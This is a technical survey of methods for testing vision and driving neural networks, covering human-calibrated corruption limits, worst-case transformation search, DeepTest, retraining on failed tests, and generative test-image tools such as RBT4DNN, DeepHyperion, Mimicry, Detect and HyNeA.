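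A tester keeps the weights fixed, states an invariance, such as "the label stays the same for every rotation up to 30 degrees", and looks for inputs that violate it. Augmentation lowers the average loss over the transformations sampled during training, so it does not guarantee the invariance. The CMU slides recommend using the same knowledge of the problem for both testing and augmentation, but a developer who does so has to keep the tests separate from the training data.

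### Limits that preserve people's answers

A transformation makes a valid test only if it preserves the label. Tilting a handwritten 6 slightly leaves it a 6, but turning it upside down makes it a 9. Enough blur or fog makes any object unrecognisable, so testers have to decide how much to apply.

The settings of the transformation are a poor guide to that limit. Adding 50 to every pixel value may reveal a car in a dark photograph and wash it out in a bright one. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, therefore measured the visible damage to each image as

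Δ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. They set Δ to 0 if the change was invisible or improved the picture. A Δ of 1 means that all the information is gone.

They then set the limits in an experiment with about 2,000 people:

1. For each of eight transformations, they made 1,000 altered photographs with varying amounts of damage.
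2. Five people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose "car" or "not car". Other participants saw the originals.
3. The researchers sorted the pictures by Δ and found the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

Accuracy held up to a Δ of 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random colour changes. These limits are specific to one image dataset. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the limit for frost was only 0.61.

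The limits also depend on the experiment. With fewer participants, only a larger drop in accuracy would count as significant, so the same procedure would tend to permit more damage to the pictures. A driver who looks for a whole second may recognise cars that the participants missed. Because accuracy is an average, some pictures within the limit may be unrecognisable, so testers should check any picture the model fails on before reporting a defect.

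Hu and colleagues turned the limits into two requirements. A model's accuracy on altered images within the limit must be at least as high as on the originals. Its answers on those images must also match its answers on the originals at least as often as they do when the images are barely altered. Testers can check this second requirement without labels.

None of 13 image classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, but many came close. Gaussian noise, for example, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars only from 99.53% to 99.08%. The pass rule required the estimated drop plus 1.645 standard errors to be zero or less, so a model with no true drop would pass only about 5% of the time. Allowing a small drop, such as half a percentage point, would make the requirement achievable.

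Many researchers instead use ImageNet-C, a standard set of altered ImageNet photographs with five preset strengths per transformation. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that these presets leave gaps in the range of visible damage. They sampled the whole range and averaged accuracy over it, giving every level of damage equal weight. In tests with 14 transformations and 7,718 participants, models fell further behind people than earlier tests had shown. Some models did slightly better than people at certain levels of damage, but none matched people across the whole range.

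People coped about equally well with different kinds of random noise, but the models' performance varied with the kind. Testers might therefore save money by measuring people's limit for one kind of noise and using it for others, but they would still need to test the model on each kind. The method does not work for rotations or shifts, because VIF cannot measure them.

### Searching for the worst permitted transformation

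A tester who tries one random rotation per image may miss the angle that causes an error. A more demanding test searches for the worst case. If T is the set of permitted transformations, the tester looks for the t in T that maximises

L(f(t(x)), y),

where f is the model, y is the correct label and L is the loss. For a classifier, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If a rotation lowers p from 0.9 to 0.2, the loss rises from 0.11 to 1.61. The tester can calculate this from the model's outputs alone, provided they include probabilities. If the model returns only a label, the tester can still try transformations until the label is wrong, but nothing shows whether an attempt came close.

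Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared several ways to search for rotations and shifts that cause errors. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image in each direction. Their grid had 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 combinations. The table gives the percentage accuracy remaining after each search, so a lower figure means the search found more errors.

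| Images | Unaltered | One random try | Worst of 10 random tries | Gradient search | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |

The gradient search used the network's weights to calculate which small change of angle or position would raise the loss fastest, and took 200 such steps. It found fewer errors than ten random tries because the loss rises and falls many times as the angle or position changes, so the search gets stuck on a low peak. On the digits, the loss also had large flat areas where the gradient gave no direction to follow.

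Random search works well when many transformations cause errors. If a share q of them fool the model on an image, the chance that k random tries include at least one of these is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 20%, ten tries succeed 89% of the time, but with q = 1% they succeed only 10% of the time. A grid is more thorough, although it can miss errors between its points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found that grid search was the most effective for rotations and shifts, and that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly further.

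A grid quickly becomes too large as testers add parameters. Eight parameters with ten values each, covering for example fog, rain, blur and brightness as well as position, would need 100 million runs per image. Evolutionary search is an alternative that also uses only the model's outputs. It starts with a random set of transformations, keeps those with the highest loss, mixes and slightly changes them to make new ones, and repeats. This saves runs if transformations similar to a harmful one are often harmful too. If they are not, it may do no better than random search, so testers should compare the two using the same number of runs. With only three parameters, a grid needs few enough runs that evolutionary search has little benefit.

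Worst-case accuracy measures how often a model is right under every permitted transformation of an image, not how often it will be right in use. For nearly every CIFAR-10 image, at least one permitted transformation made the network misclassify it, but the network was right on 61% of randomly transformed images. That 61% would estimate accuracy in use only if cameras tilted by 30 degrees as often as by 3.

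Rotating a picture also cuts off its corners, which might have removed something important. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by placing each picture on a larger black canvas and training new networks on the padded pictures. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so lost corners cannot explain the errors.

### DeepTest's driving scenes

DeepTest was an early attempt to test driving networks with altered images. Tian and colleagues applied it to the networks that finished second, third and sixth in a public competition to predict a car's steering angle from camera images. The tool searched for combinations of transformations that activated more units inside the networks, so the search was not black-box. The oracle, however, used only the networks' outputs and human labels.

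The oracle's rule is that fog, rain or a slight blur should hardly change the steering. An altered image passes if

(h − s)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where h is the human driver's angle for the original image, s is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ. Angles run from −1 to 1, which represents 25 degrees in each direction. With an MSE of 0.06, which Tian and colleagues measured for one network, and λ = 5, the rule would tolerate an error of 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees.

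At λ = 5, the tool reported 6,339 errors. Fog accounted for 4,448 of them, and 4,112 of those came from a single network, so the total mostly reflects one network's errors in fog. The total also depends heavily on λ. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced the errors in rain from 6,133 to 63. The researchers reviewed the reported errors and judged 130, or about 2%, to be false alarms, though they describe this check as subjective.

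For simple changes such as rotation, they had to decide which settings left the correct steering angle about the same. They kept a setting only if the network's mean squared error on the altered images stayed within 0.03 of its error on the originals. This rule avoids some false alarms, but it also discards any setting that makes the network much worse overall. Limits based on people's answers avoid this problem because they do not depend on the network under test.

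### Adding the failures to the training data

Developers often respond to failed tests by adding them to the training data. Engstrom and colleagues built this into training. At each step, they tried ten random transformations of an image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training take about six times as long. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of ordinary augmentation.

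| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid search | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 52.8 |

On ImageNet, training with random augmentation lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by ten points and barely improved worst-case accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random augmentations raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs.

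However, the improvement can be narrow. A rotated picture has empty corners, which the researchers filled either with black or with a reflection of the picture. Networks trained with one filling lost a lot of accuracy when tested with the other. Networks trained on a random mixture of the two did about as well on each filling as networks trained on that filling alone.

Training a model to withstand one kind of change may not protect it against another. One digit classifier trained to withstand tiny worst-case pixel changes had 1.2% accuracy in the grid search over rotations and shifts, compared with 26.0% after standard training.

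Tian and colleagues retrained one of their driving networks on its original data plus two thirds of their foggy and rainy images. On the remaining third, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But both parts used the same Photoshop effects, so the network may have learned to cope with those filters rather than with real weather. They also split the images at random, so both parts probably contained nearly identical frames from the same stretch of road. More recently, Shen and colleagues report that training on their altered images brings models closer to human performance, though this result is also for the kinds of damage they generated.

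### Training on CheckList's own tests

Luz de Araujo and Roth measured how far such repairs carry over to other requirements. They used CheckList's tests for sentiment analysis, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. These tests are grouped into classes, such as negation. Each class contains several functionalities, such as "a negated positive statement is negative", and each functionality has many test cases.

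They trained BERT models on some of the tests and then scored them on

1. new cases of functionalities that they had used in training;
2. a functionality they had left out;
3. a whole class they had left out;
4. a whole test type they had left out, such as all the invariance tests.

For the last three, they cross-validated over requirements instead of examples, repeating the training until they had left out each functionality, class or test type once.

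Their main score is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the pass rate on the tests and b is the score on ordinary held-out data. It is low if either a or b is low. The table gives averages over 24 combinations of training data and training method.

| Task | Functionality left out | Class left out | Test type left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 86.0 | 78.2 | 69.5 |
| Duplicate questions | 75.0 | 72.2 | 71.6 |
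| Reading comprehension | 49.2 | 46.7 | 43.5 |

Every combination scored higher on new cases of functionalities included in training than on any functionality left out. A developer who held back only some of the cases from each template for testing would therefore have overestimated how well the repair worked.

The repairs still carried over in some tasks when a class was left out. On sentiment, 20 of the 24 combinations beat the unrepaired model, by up to 12.8 points. Only 7 did so on duplicate questions, and none did significantly on reading comprehension.

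Some models learned to pass invariance tests by giving almost the same answer every time. One sentiment model was trained on ordinary reviews and then only on invariance and directional tests. It classified 95% of ordinary reviews as negative, although only 47% were. Some reading comprehension models answered with the first word of the text or a full stop.

A repair can also damage a closely related behaviour. Swapping the names in "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" produces a duplicate question, but swapping them in "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not. Models trained on only one of these patterns tended to give the same answer for the other, and did worse on it than models trained on neither.

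Mixing the tests with ordinary examples prevented much of the damage. Models trained first on ordinary data and then on tests alone scored an average of 67.5 on ordinary held-out data. Models trained on a mixture in the second round averaged 88.0, but still scored slightly below the unrepaired models in all three tasks. Luz de Araujo and Roth advised against training on behavioural tests with the methods available in 2023.

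### Tests to keep out of the repair

Suppose a driving network steers badly in artificial fog, and its developers add 5,000 foggy images to the training data. Several problems could remain, and each needs its own test.

| Test after the repair | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The images that failed | The network still makes the same mistakes |
| New roads with the same fog filter | It has memorised the training images |
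| Recordings of real fog, or fog from different software | It has learned to handle only the filter |
| Requirements left out of the repair, such as those for glare or spray | The repair does not carry over, or has harmed other behaviour |
| The original held-out test set | Its ordinary accuracy has fallen |

The images that the network failed on remain useful as regression tests, which check that an old fault has not returned. Passing them is weak evidence that the network can handle fog, because the developers trained it on those images. Better evidence comes from requirements and generators that the developers set aside before the repair.

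Like a held-out test set, those reserved tests become less reliable with reuse, so developers who use them for a second repair need new tests to check that repair.

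## Generating test images from a written requirement

To test the rule about close vehicles, a tester needs images of them, such as a lorry ten metres ahead of the camera. The collected data may include only a few, and blurring or rotating a photograph of an empty road won't add a vehicle to it. RBT4DNN, the method Mozumder and colleagues built around their written requirements, fine-tunes an image generator to produce more of these images.

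### From precondition to test images

Starting with a requirement and a collection of images, testers

1. label each image with the glossary terms that are true of it;
2. keep the images whose terms satisfy the precondition, and caption each one with the precondition's wording;
3. fine-tune a text-to-image model on these captioned images;
4. prompt the fine-tuned model with the same wording to generate as many test images as they need;
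5. run the model under test on the generated images and check each output against the postcondition.

Mozumder and colleagues labelled each kind of image differently. For handwritten digits, they used an existing program that measures thickness, slant and height, and divided the measurements into bands such as "very thick". For driving, they used a scene graph, which lists the objects in a scene and the relations between them. Suppose the graph records that the camera car is in lane 1, lane 2 is to the left of lane 1, and car 17 is in lane 2. A program can follow these links and label car 17 "in the lane to the left". For faces and animals, they used an AI model's yes-or-no answers.

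They started from Flux, an open text-to-image model with 12 billion weights. It is a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed code for each image instead of the pixels. In training, such a model learns to remove noise from these codes using captions. To make a new picture, it starts from a code of random noise, removes the noise in steps guided by the prompt, and converts the result into pixels. A different random start gives a different picture, so one precondition can yield thousands of images.

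Adjusting all 12 billion weights for each requirement would be slow, and a rare precondition supplies few images to learn from. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a matrix of weights W, with d rows and k columns, by

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. With d = k = 3,000 and r = 16, training adjusts 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million. Mozumder and colleagues trained a separate addition for each requirement. This took between 52 and 83 minutes on average, depending on the dataset, on one high-end graphics processor. On the digits, they also tried training a single addition for all the requirements, but its images matched the preconditions less often.

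### The requirements and the models under test

Of the 23 requirements, six concern digits, six faces, seven driving and four ImageNet photographs. The digit and face requirements pair a known label with a feature that rarely appears with it in the data. For example, the model must still label a very thick 7 as a 7, and must still classify a person wearing eyeglasses and a hat as wearing eyeglasses.

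The digit classifier had a test accuracy of 99.49%, the eyeglasses classifier 90.34%, and the three ImageNet classifiers between 85.4% and 87.1%. The driving network had a mean squared error of 0.010 for steering and 0.331 for acceleration. For each requirement, the researchers generated 1,000 images, ran the model on them and counted the failures, then repeated the whole test nine more times.

### Whether the images satisfy the precondition

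To check the generated images, Mozumder and colleagues trained another classifier for each glossary term. An image counted as a match if the classifiers' outputs satisfied the whole precondition. On average across the 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving, 91.9% of the images matched. The average was 95.2% for faces and 82.3% for driving, where individual requirements ranged from 65% to 97%.

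These classifiers averaged 94.5% accuracy on real data, and the chance of an error grows with the number of terms in the precondition. If three classifiers were each right 94.5% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right on only 84% of images. The researchers therefore tested the classifiers on held-out images whose labels satisfied the precondition. The classifiers accepted 98.8% of the digit images, 94.8% of the driving images and 85.2% of the faces.

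The generated driving images matched about 12 points less often than the held-out ones, so the classifiers' ordinary error rate does not explain the whole shortfall. The generated faces matched more often than the real ones, partly because some of the real faces had wrong labels. Mozumder and colleagues looked at ten portraits that people had labelled as showing eyeglasses and wavy hair but that the classifiers rejected, and found that one showed no glasses and four showed no wavy hair. The generator may also produce unusually clear examples of wavy hair, which would make the images easier for the classifiers and perhaps for the model under test.

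Agreement was lowest, at 65%, for the driving requirement with a car in the leftmost lane, away from any intersection. The researchers published four images that the classifiers had rejected. Three clearly showed the car in the left lane, and the fourth had no lane markings to go by. The true agreement may therefore be higher, but four images are too few to tell by how much.

### Measuring realism and diversity

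Mozumder and colleagues measured realism with the kernel inception distance (KID), which compares the generated images with the training images that satisfy the same precondition. A pretrained network first converts each picture into a list of numbers that describes its visual features. KID is then

average k(g, g′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(g, t),

where g and g′ are generated images, t and t′ are training images, and k measures how similar two lists of features are. If the two sets have the same features, pictures from different sets are as similar as pictures from the same set, and KID is close to zero.

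For the rule about a close vehicle, KID fell from 0.149 with Flux alone to 0.036 after fine-tuning. Across digits and driving, fine-tuning reduced KID by an average of 75%. On faces, the average reduction was only 1.3% when a model had supplied the labels, probably because Flux could already draw realistic faces.

For diversity, the researchers compared how often the glossary terms occur in the generated images and in the matching training images. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

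½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. If a term is true of 50% of the training images and 80% of the generated ones, the divergence for that term is about 0.07 with base-2 logarithms. Across all glossary terms, the fine-tuned generators scored between 0.02 and 0.05 on the driving requirements, and Flux alone scored between 0.07 and 0.30.

Both measures give a generator a higher score when its images are more similar to those used for fine-tuning. A generator that had memorised those images would score almost perfectly on both, although its tests would add nothing to the existing data. The diversity measure also does not cover anything the glossary leaves out, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead.

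### Estimating false alarms

The models failed at least one test for 17 of the 19 requirements. Almost all of the driving network's failures were on the three acceleration requirements. It passed at least 99.7% of the tests for each of the four steering requirements, which include the rule against steering right in the rightmost lane. Since a car has to steer right on a right-hand bend, either few of the images showed such bends or the network did not follow them, and the pass rate would be high in either case.

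Some failures could have come from bad images. Mozumder and colleagues therefore inspected ten sets of tests with pass rates below 90%. For each set, several members of the team independently examined 30 images on which the model had failed. They agreed that all 300 images were realistic, and disagreed about the precondition on 1.7% of them. They then estimated the false-alarm rate as

(1 − m)(1 − p),

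where m is the share of inspected failures whose images satisfied the precondition, and p is the pass rate. With a pass rate of 85% and m = 90%, the estimate would be 0.1 × 0.15, or 1.5%. All ten estimates were below 11.5%.

The published false-alarm rate is a share of all tests, including those the model passed. A developer deciding whether to investigate a failure needs to know 1 − m, the share of failures that are false. That share can be high even when the published rate is low. If a model passes 95% of its tests, the published rate cannot exceed 5%, even if every failure is false. The team did not estimate 1 − m for the digit, face and driving requirements with pass rates above 90%, so false alarms could make up most of the failures on some of them.

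The inspections make it unlikely that bad images caused most of the failures in the sets the team examined, apart from one driving requirement about green lights. But the team inspected only 30 images per set, and even if all 30 satisfy the precondition, the 95% upper bound on the share of false failures is about 10%. The inspectors had also developed the method, so a check by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

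These 30-image inspections covered only failures, so they do not show how many passed tests used images that broke the precondition. Such images provide no evidence about the requirement, but passes on them still raise the pass rate. Suppose 1,000 tests produce 100 failures, of which 90 are genuine, and only 820 of the images satisfy the precondition. The model then fails on 90 of the 820 relevant images, or 11%, although genuine failures make up only 9% of all tests.

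### The distant red light

The driving network very often failed the requirement to decelerate when a red or yellow light controls its lane. The inspected images showed a red light controlling the lane, but the light was far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest a developer might add "within 25 metres" to the precondition.

The false-alarm calculation accounts for bad images but not for a badly written requirement. These images satisfied the precondition as written, so the calculation counted the failures as genuine.

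Even 25 metres may not be the right limit at every speed. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 32 metres to stop, so it should already be slowing down 25 metres from the light. At 30 km/h it needs only about 12 metres, and its driver could reasonably wait before braking. A car already stopped at the line cannot slow down further. The requirement therefore needs a condition on speed as well as distance.

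Developers should base such limits on braking distances or the law, not on the network's results. If they chose the distance at which the network started to pass, the revised requirement would describe what the network already does.

### The green light with a car in the way

Under another requirement, the model shall accelerate when the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres in the same lane. About 11.3% of the tests failed. All 30 inspected failures showed a vehicle within 10 metres in the car's lane, so the driving network had been right not to accelerate. Since all 30 were false alarms, the 95% lower bound on the share of failures that were false is about 90%. Most tests passed, so false alarms made up only an estimated 11.3% of all tests.

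Mozumder and colleagues suspected that the generator had not learned the distance precisely. Its fine-tuning images included scenes with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead, which satisfy the precondition, and the generator may have drawn some of those vehicles too close. They removed these scenes, fine-tuned Flux again and generated 1,000 new tests. Only one failed, and its image also broke the precondition, so the estimated false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%.

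The pass rate rose from about 88.7% to 99.9% without any change to the driving network, which is good evidence that the generator had caused the earlier failures. However, the new tests cover less of the requirement. The requirement still applies when another vehicle is 20 metres ahead, but the generator is no longer trained on such scenes, so the second test gives little evidence about how the network behaves in them.

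The 10-metre limit is also hard for people to apply because, as Mozumder and colleagues point out, they can hardly tell from an image whether a vehicle is 9.5 or 10.5 metres away. To test both sides of the limit reliably, testers would need distances from another source, such as a simulator.

### Insects, daisies and ticks

On the four ImageNet requirements, the three classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. These pass rates are higher than the classifiers' ordinary accuracy because the postconditions accept any label in a broad group, such as insects.

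The insect requirement had the lowest pass rate, and the researchers examined 932 failures on it across the three classifiers. In 36.3% of cases, all three classifiers failed on the same image, and the most frequent wrong labels for those images were "cardoon" and "daisy", both large flowers. One image shows a moth on a daisy. An ImageNet classifier has to choose one label, so "daisy" is a reasonable answer if the flower is prominent. A better precondition would exclude images that prominently show a second object from one of ImageNet's classes.

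Other failures were specific to one classifier. One of the three often labeled the images "tick", although ticks have eight legs and the precondition specifies six. Such a failure is more useful to a developer because the other classifiers did not have the same problem with those images.

From manual inspection, the researchers estimated a false-alarm rate of 2.3% for the insect tests. The classifiers failed at most 6.3% of those tests. If the researchers used the same formula as before, more than a third of the reported failures were false alarms.

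### Learning from the same collected data

The driving generator was fine-tuned on images from a collection of 10,885 pictures of one simulated town. The driving network was also trained on images made with that simulator. Flux was trained on a much wider range of images, but fine-tuning makes its output look more like the town, and the realism score improves as it does. The generated tests may therefore omit the same conditions that the network's training data omits.

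Labelling errors can also lead the generator and the classifiers that check the precondition to make the same mistake. Suppose the labelling program treated cars parked at the kerb as being in the driving lane. The generator would be fine-tuned on images of parked cars and learn to draw them. The classifiers learn from the same labels, so they would probably accept these images. Agreement with the precondition would be high, and only a person looking at the images would notice the mistake.

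When a precondition is rare, there are also few images to learn from, although this is when testers most need new ones. A condition present in 0.5% of the driving collection would supply about 54 images, and some could be neighbouring frames from the same drive. Several of the digit and face requirements had fewer than 300 matching images. If a condition never occurs in the collection, there are no images for this kind of fine-tuning. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) proposes adapting the generator to individual images, which avoids the need for a curated dataset. Its tests are still limited to what the underlying generator can draw.

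### Changing what the requirement does not mention

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same driving network on features that should not affect its response. For each requirement, the researchers used RBT4DNN's generators to produce 100 images that satisfied the precondition and that the network handled correctly. An image-editing model then made ten versions of each image, with instructions to change only one feature, such as the background or the colour of the vehicle ahead. A second AI model compared the versions that the network got wrong with their originals and described what had changed. The researchers grouped similar descriptions and used the most common ones to choose narrower features for the next round.

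Changing only the vehicle's colour or type exposed cases where the network broke the rule about close vehicles. The network accelerated in 39.7% of tests with a green vehicle, 11.3% with a blue one and 10.5% with a truck. The original glossary did not cover vehicle colour, so a generator could match the training data closely on every glossary term and still produce few green vehicles. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) also finds that networks rely on incidental features, including visual traits that tend to occur together.

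Changing the background had a larger effect on some requirements and none on others.

| Situation | Required response | Tests passed after background changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle close ahead | Do not accelerate | 100% |
| Red or yellow light | Decelerate | 100% |
| Green light, no vehicle close ahead | Accelerate | 36.3% |
| Rightmost lane | Do not steer right | 100% |
| Vehicle close on the right | Do not steer right | 100% |
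| Leftmost lane | Do not steer left | 9.7% |
| Vehicle close on the left | Do not steer left | 14.4% |

A network that responded to most unfamiliar backgrounds by slowing down and steering left would produce nearly the same results. It would pass all four requirements with perfect scores without responding to the vehicles, lanes or lights. Mozumder and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but testers could check it by looking at the tested network's outputs. Testers should also check how far the network steered, since some violations may be too small to matter.

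In the RBT4DNN experiments, the network had passed at least 99.7% of the tests for both requirements against steering left. Its failures on the edited images suggest that those high scores depended on backgrounds like those in its training data. The edits might have broken the requirements' preconditions, but for the requirements with the most failures, the classifiers accepted about 90% of the edited images as meeting them.

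The green-light result is harder to interpret. The classifiers accepted 84.3% of the images with changed backgrounds, but only 71.4% of those with changed tree density. After inspecting examples, Mozumder and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were rejecting valid images, because the roads and surrounding objects had not changed. They also noted that the green light was not clearly visible in some of the original images. If the light is not visible, the image contains no evidence that the network should accelerate, so its failure to do so may be another false alarm.

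## Searching generative models for valid failures

RBT4DNN uses its generator to produce random test images for a precondition. If a driving network fails on one in 10,000 of these images, testers would have to generate about 10,000 on average to find one failure. A search can find a failure with far fewer images because it uses the network's response to each image to choose what to generate next.

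Many of these searches take place in a generative model's latent space, where each point is a list of numbers, called a code, that the model turns into a picture. Nearby codes usually give similar pictures, so a small change to a code might turn a face slightly or brighten a street, while a small random change to the pixels would only add speckle.

### The search loop

Suppose a tester wants an image of a handwritten 5 that a classifier misreads. A simple search goes as follows:

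1. Pick a random code z, generate the image G(z), and confirm that it shows a 5 and that the classifier reads it as a 5.
2. Change the code slightly to z′ and generate G(z′).
3. Run the classifier on the new image and calculate a score that is lower when the image is closer to a failure.
4. Keep z′ if its score is lower than the current code's score. Otherwise return to the current code.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the classifier misreads an image or the budget runs out.
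6. Store any failure and start again from a new code.

The score can combine three aims:

score = m + a·d − b·e.

Here m is the classifier's confidence in "5" minus its highest confidence in any other digit, d is the distance between the new image and the original, and e is the distance between the new image and the nearest stored failure. The tester chooses the weights a and b. If the classifier gives 0.70 to "5" and 0.20 to "6", m is 0.50. If a change to the code moves these to 0.45 and 0.50, m is −0.05 and the classifier's answer has changed to "6". The term with d keeps the new image close to the original, which is known to show a 5. The term with e stops the search from finding the same failure repeatedly.

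This loop is black-box. A gradient search usually needs far fewer runs, but it uses the classifier's weights to calculate each change to the code.

### Maps of named features

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) looks for failures across as wide a range of input features as possible. It tests a digit classifier and a network that steers a simulated car. It represents a digit by the points that control its curves, and a road by points along its centre line. Moving these points has the same purpose as changing a latent code, but a person has to design the representation for each kind of input, which is practical for digits and much harder for photographs.

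The researchers asked people to look at existing inputs and name how they differed. For digits, the features were boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. For roads, they were smoothness, complexity and orientation. Each feature also needs a formula to measure it. The formula for digit discontinuity had a correlation of 0.90 with the feature it was meant to measure, but the one for digit smoothness had a correlation of only 0.05.

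The chosen features form the axes of a map divided into cells. Each cell holds one input, which is the one closest to failure among all those found with that combination of features. At each step, the tool

1. picks a filled cell at random and slightly changes its input;
2. runs the model on the new input and measures the input's features;
3. puts the new input in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds an input further from failure.

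The tool picks cells at random instead of always starting from the worst input. This spreads the search across the map, so the score needs no separate term for diversity. For the digit classifier, the score is m from the formula above. For the car, it is the smallest value of w/2 − d during the drive, where w is the width of the lane and d is the car's distance from the lane's centre. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that drifts up to 1.5 metres from the centre scores 0.5. A negative score means the car's centre has left the lane.

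Zohdinasab and colleagues report that earlier tools exposed failures in only a narrow part of the map, while DeepHyperion found them across different regions. Such a map can show a developer that a classifier can fail on faint digits with gaps, but not how often it does, because each cell holds the worst input the search found. The classifier may handle most such digits correctly.

### Mixing two codes to find a boundary

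Boundary testing looks for inputs where a small change would alter a model's output. Mimicry, a tool from 2025, finds them by mixing two of the codes that the generator StyleGAN turns into images. StyleGAN applies a code separately at each of its layers. Early layers mostly control shape and pose, and later layers control details such as texture and lighting.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, use a simple version of the method. If the classifier's second choice for a picture of a 4 is "9", their tool mixes the codes for the two digits in some of the layers:

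mixed code = (1 − λ) × code for 4 + λ × code for 9.

It then looks for the smallest λ that changes the classifier's answer. If the answer is still "4" at λ = 0.5, it tries 0.75; otherwise it tries 0.25. Ten such halvings locate the change to within about 0.001, provided the answer changes only once as λ increases. The original Mimicry instead evolves a population of mixtures. Both versions need only the classifier's outputs.

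A changed answer is a failure only if people still see a 4. With enough of the second code in the mixture, the picture really is a 9, and the classifier should label it as one. Close to the boundary, the picture may be so ambiguous that neither answer is clearly wrong.

### Changing one feature at a time

Mixing two codes changes many features at once, so a failure does not show which of them mattered. Detect, the tool presented in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, changes one number in a StyleGAN code at a time. The generator for faces has 9,088 such numbers, called channels, and many of them control something recognisable, such as eyebrows or glasses. To test a classifier that detects glasses, the tool

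1. generates a face and calculates which channels most affect the classifier's score for glasses;
2. shifts each of the leading channels by a fixed amount, and keeps those that lower the score by more than 40%;
3. shows an AI model the face before and after each change, and asks whether the glasses changed;
4. records any other change, such as higher eyebrows, as a feature that the classifier should have ignored;
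5. adjusts the changes that did affect the glasses until the classifier is about to change its answer, and asks the AI model to label the resulting pictures.

The researchers tested two glasses classifiers and found a difference that their held-out accuracies, 99.70% and 99.17%, did not show. Of the channels that influenced the more accurate classifier, 68 affected the glasses and 36 affected something irrelevant. For the other classifier, 39 affected the glasses and 56 affected something irrelevant. The irrelevant features included eyebrow height and clothing for the first classifier, and face width and lighting for the second.

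The channel counts add up to 104 for one classifier and 95 for the other, although the researchers had selected only 94 and 60 different channels. Some channels must therefore count as relevant in some faces and irrelevant in others, so a channel does not always control a single feature. A 40% fall in the score also may not change the classifier's answer. For example, if the score for glasses falls from 10 to 6, the classifier still reports glasses.

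The researchers compared a simplified version of Detect with Mimicry, using 50 starting codes for each task. The simplified version took 1.3 seconds per test for glasses, compared with 97 for Mimicry, and 3.7 seconds for dog breeds, compared with 12.3. It also changed the pictures less, but Mimicry got closer to the boundary in the car detection task.

Much of Detect's speed comes from gradients. Without them, the tool has to run the classifier once for each of the 9,088 channels. This black-box version took 140 seconds to find influential channels, compared with 5.5 seconds for the fastest gradient version, and the channels it chose lowered the classifier's score only about an eighth as much.

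The team also retrained the last layer of the more accurate classifier on a mixture of real and generated faces. Its accuracy on held-out generated faces rose from 93.5% to 100%, while its accuracy on real faces stayed at 99.7%. The held-out faces came from the same generator as the training faces, so this repair may also be narrow.

### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models can generate a wider range of realistic images than StyleGAN, but they are slow, so a search that needs thousands of images per test takes a long time. HyNeA, presented in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, uses gradients to reduce this to a few dozen.

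HyNeA first generates a picture from random noise. It then attaches a trainable copy of part of the diffusion model, with connections that start at zero so that the copy has no effect at first. At each step, it adjusts the copy to lower

distance from the first picture + loss for a chosen wrong answer,

and generates the picture again. It stops when the model under test changes its answer. This objective has no term for diversity, so variety comes from starting each test with new noise.

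The researchers tested three ImageNet classifiers on ten classes, a classifier of ten facial attributes, and an object detector for driving scenes. They compared HyNeA with Mimicry and with GIFTbench, a tool that recombines and perturbs a diffusion model's codes without using gradients. Each tool made ten tests per class, although GIFTbench covered only two of the ImageNet classes.

| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
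|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed, ImageNet | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
| Answers changed, faces | 100% | 1% | 47% |
| Answers changed, driving | 100% | Not tested | 72% |
| Runs of the classifier per ImageNet test | 17–25 | About 2,500 | 282–700 |
| Seconds per ImageNet test | 64–98 | 109–121 | 190–213 |
| Label preserved according to people, ImageNet | 79% | 29% | 46% |

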